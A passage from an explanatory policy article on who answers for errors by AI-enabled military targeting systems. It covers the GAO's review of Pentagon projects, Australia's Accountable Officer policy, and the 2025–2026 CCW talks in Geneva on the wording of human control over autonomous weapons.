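The Pentagon also set out guidelines on responsible AI in a 2021 memo, but the GAO's report suggests that its project teams follow them unevenly. The GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and without monitoring no one can answer for a system's error rate. Alissa Czyz, who directed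 the review, told KJZZ that the guidelines were "a memo" and "not a department instruction". The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

### Australia's Accountable Officers

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an "identifiable Defence official", called the Accountable Officer, to be accountable for what AI-enabled functions do. The role passes from one official to another as a system moves from purchase into service, and each transfer must be in writing. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must document and accept the system's risks and limitations and explain them to the next officer. Accountable Officers can delegate tasks but remain accountable for them.

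Suppose Australia owned the software that listed the hospital. Investigators could find out who the Accountable Officer was on the day of the strike and what his predecessor had told him. If the handover papers warned that the software could not recognise outdated records, and he had neither fixed the fault nor trained reviewers to check for such records, he would have had the relevant information and some power to act on it. If his predecessor had known about the fault and left it out of the papers, the predecessor would still be accountable, because under the policy all officials are accountable for their own contributions.

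The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. These people look after equipment rather than direct campaigns, and the policy does not explicitly authorise them to halt strikes. It requires them to monitor and report how they detect and correct unintentional harm, but does not specifically require an error rate. It is also unclear who would fill the role if the software belonged to an ally, as in The Cove's example.

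The Cove article accepts the policy's principles but argues that Australia has not yet published a standard for the commander who must approve a strike. It ends by reminding officers, "You can say no." The institution needs to support that advice, because an officer who expects to lose his post for refusing will probably approve the strike.

### The text that went to Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United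 Nations transcript.

A draft from the previous winter, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Meaningful Human Command* notes that the experts had replaced "meaningful human control" with this phrase. It objects to the older phrase because it implies that people will manage machines closely, even as the machines become more capable. The newer phrase avoids that assumption, but a government that releases a swarm over a city could say that the context made it appropriate.

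The wording then changed again. The Greek delegate said he preferred the original but could accept "control and human judgment", because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. The chair also moved the clause from the part about existing law to the part about specific duties for autonomous weapons, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks. Supporters of new rules could use that move to argue that the clause adds something to the law.

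The March 2026 draft stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", according to *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The draft also referred to a "chain of human command and control". This language would prevent a government from blaming the software for the hospital. But it would not help investigators choose between the analyst, the approving officer and the commander, who are all humans in that chain.

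### Why some states oppose binding rules

The United States and Russia, among others, argue that existing law is enough. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions already apply to every weapon, autonomous or not. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control "do not establish new legal standards". It added that they do not require constant, direct human control at every stage of a weapon's use, and that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

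Part of this case is strong. A rule of constant control could forbid a drone from continuing after it lost its radio link, even if the commander had carefully chosen a lone radar in a desert as the target. Existing law also covers campaigns in which officers approve targets from a list, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons might not. But existing law leaves much to each government. The duty to take precautions, for example, does not specify how old a record may be or whether anyone must keep a log of the check. The ICRC also warns that what autonomous weapons will do is difficult to predict and limit, which makes the existing rules harder to obey.

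The two sides met at the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups had asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for an instrument. But the conference decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

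At UN talks on "killer robots", the members agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, Anews reports, so the members have committed to further work but not to a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

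Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. The new treaty might still put some pressure on them, but it would not bind the forces that fought in Gaza and struck Minab.

A defence minister could now require expiry dates for target records, logs of reviews, and random checks to measure the error rate, without the consent of any other country. None of the arguments against a treaty is a reason not to do so.
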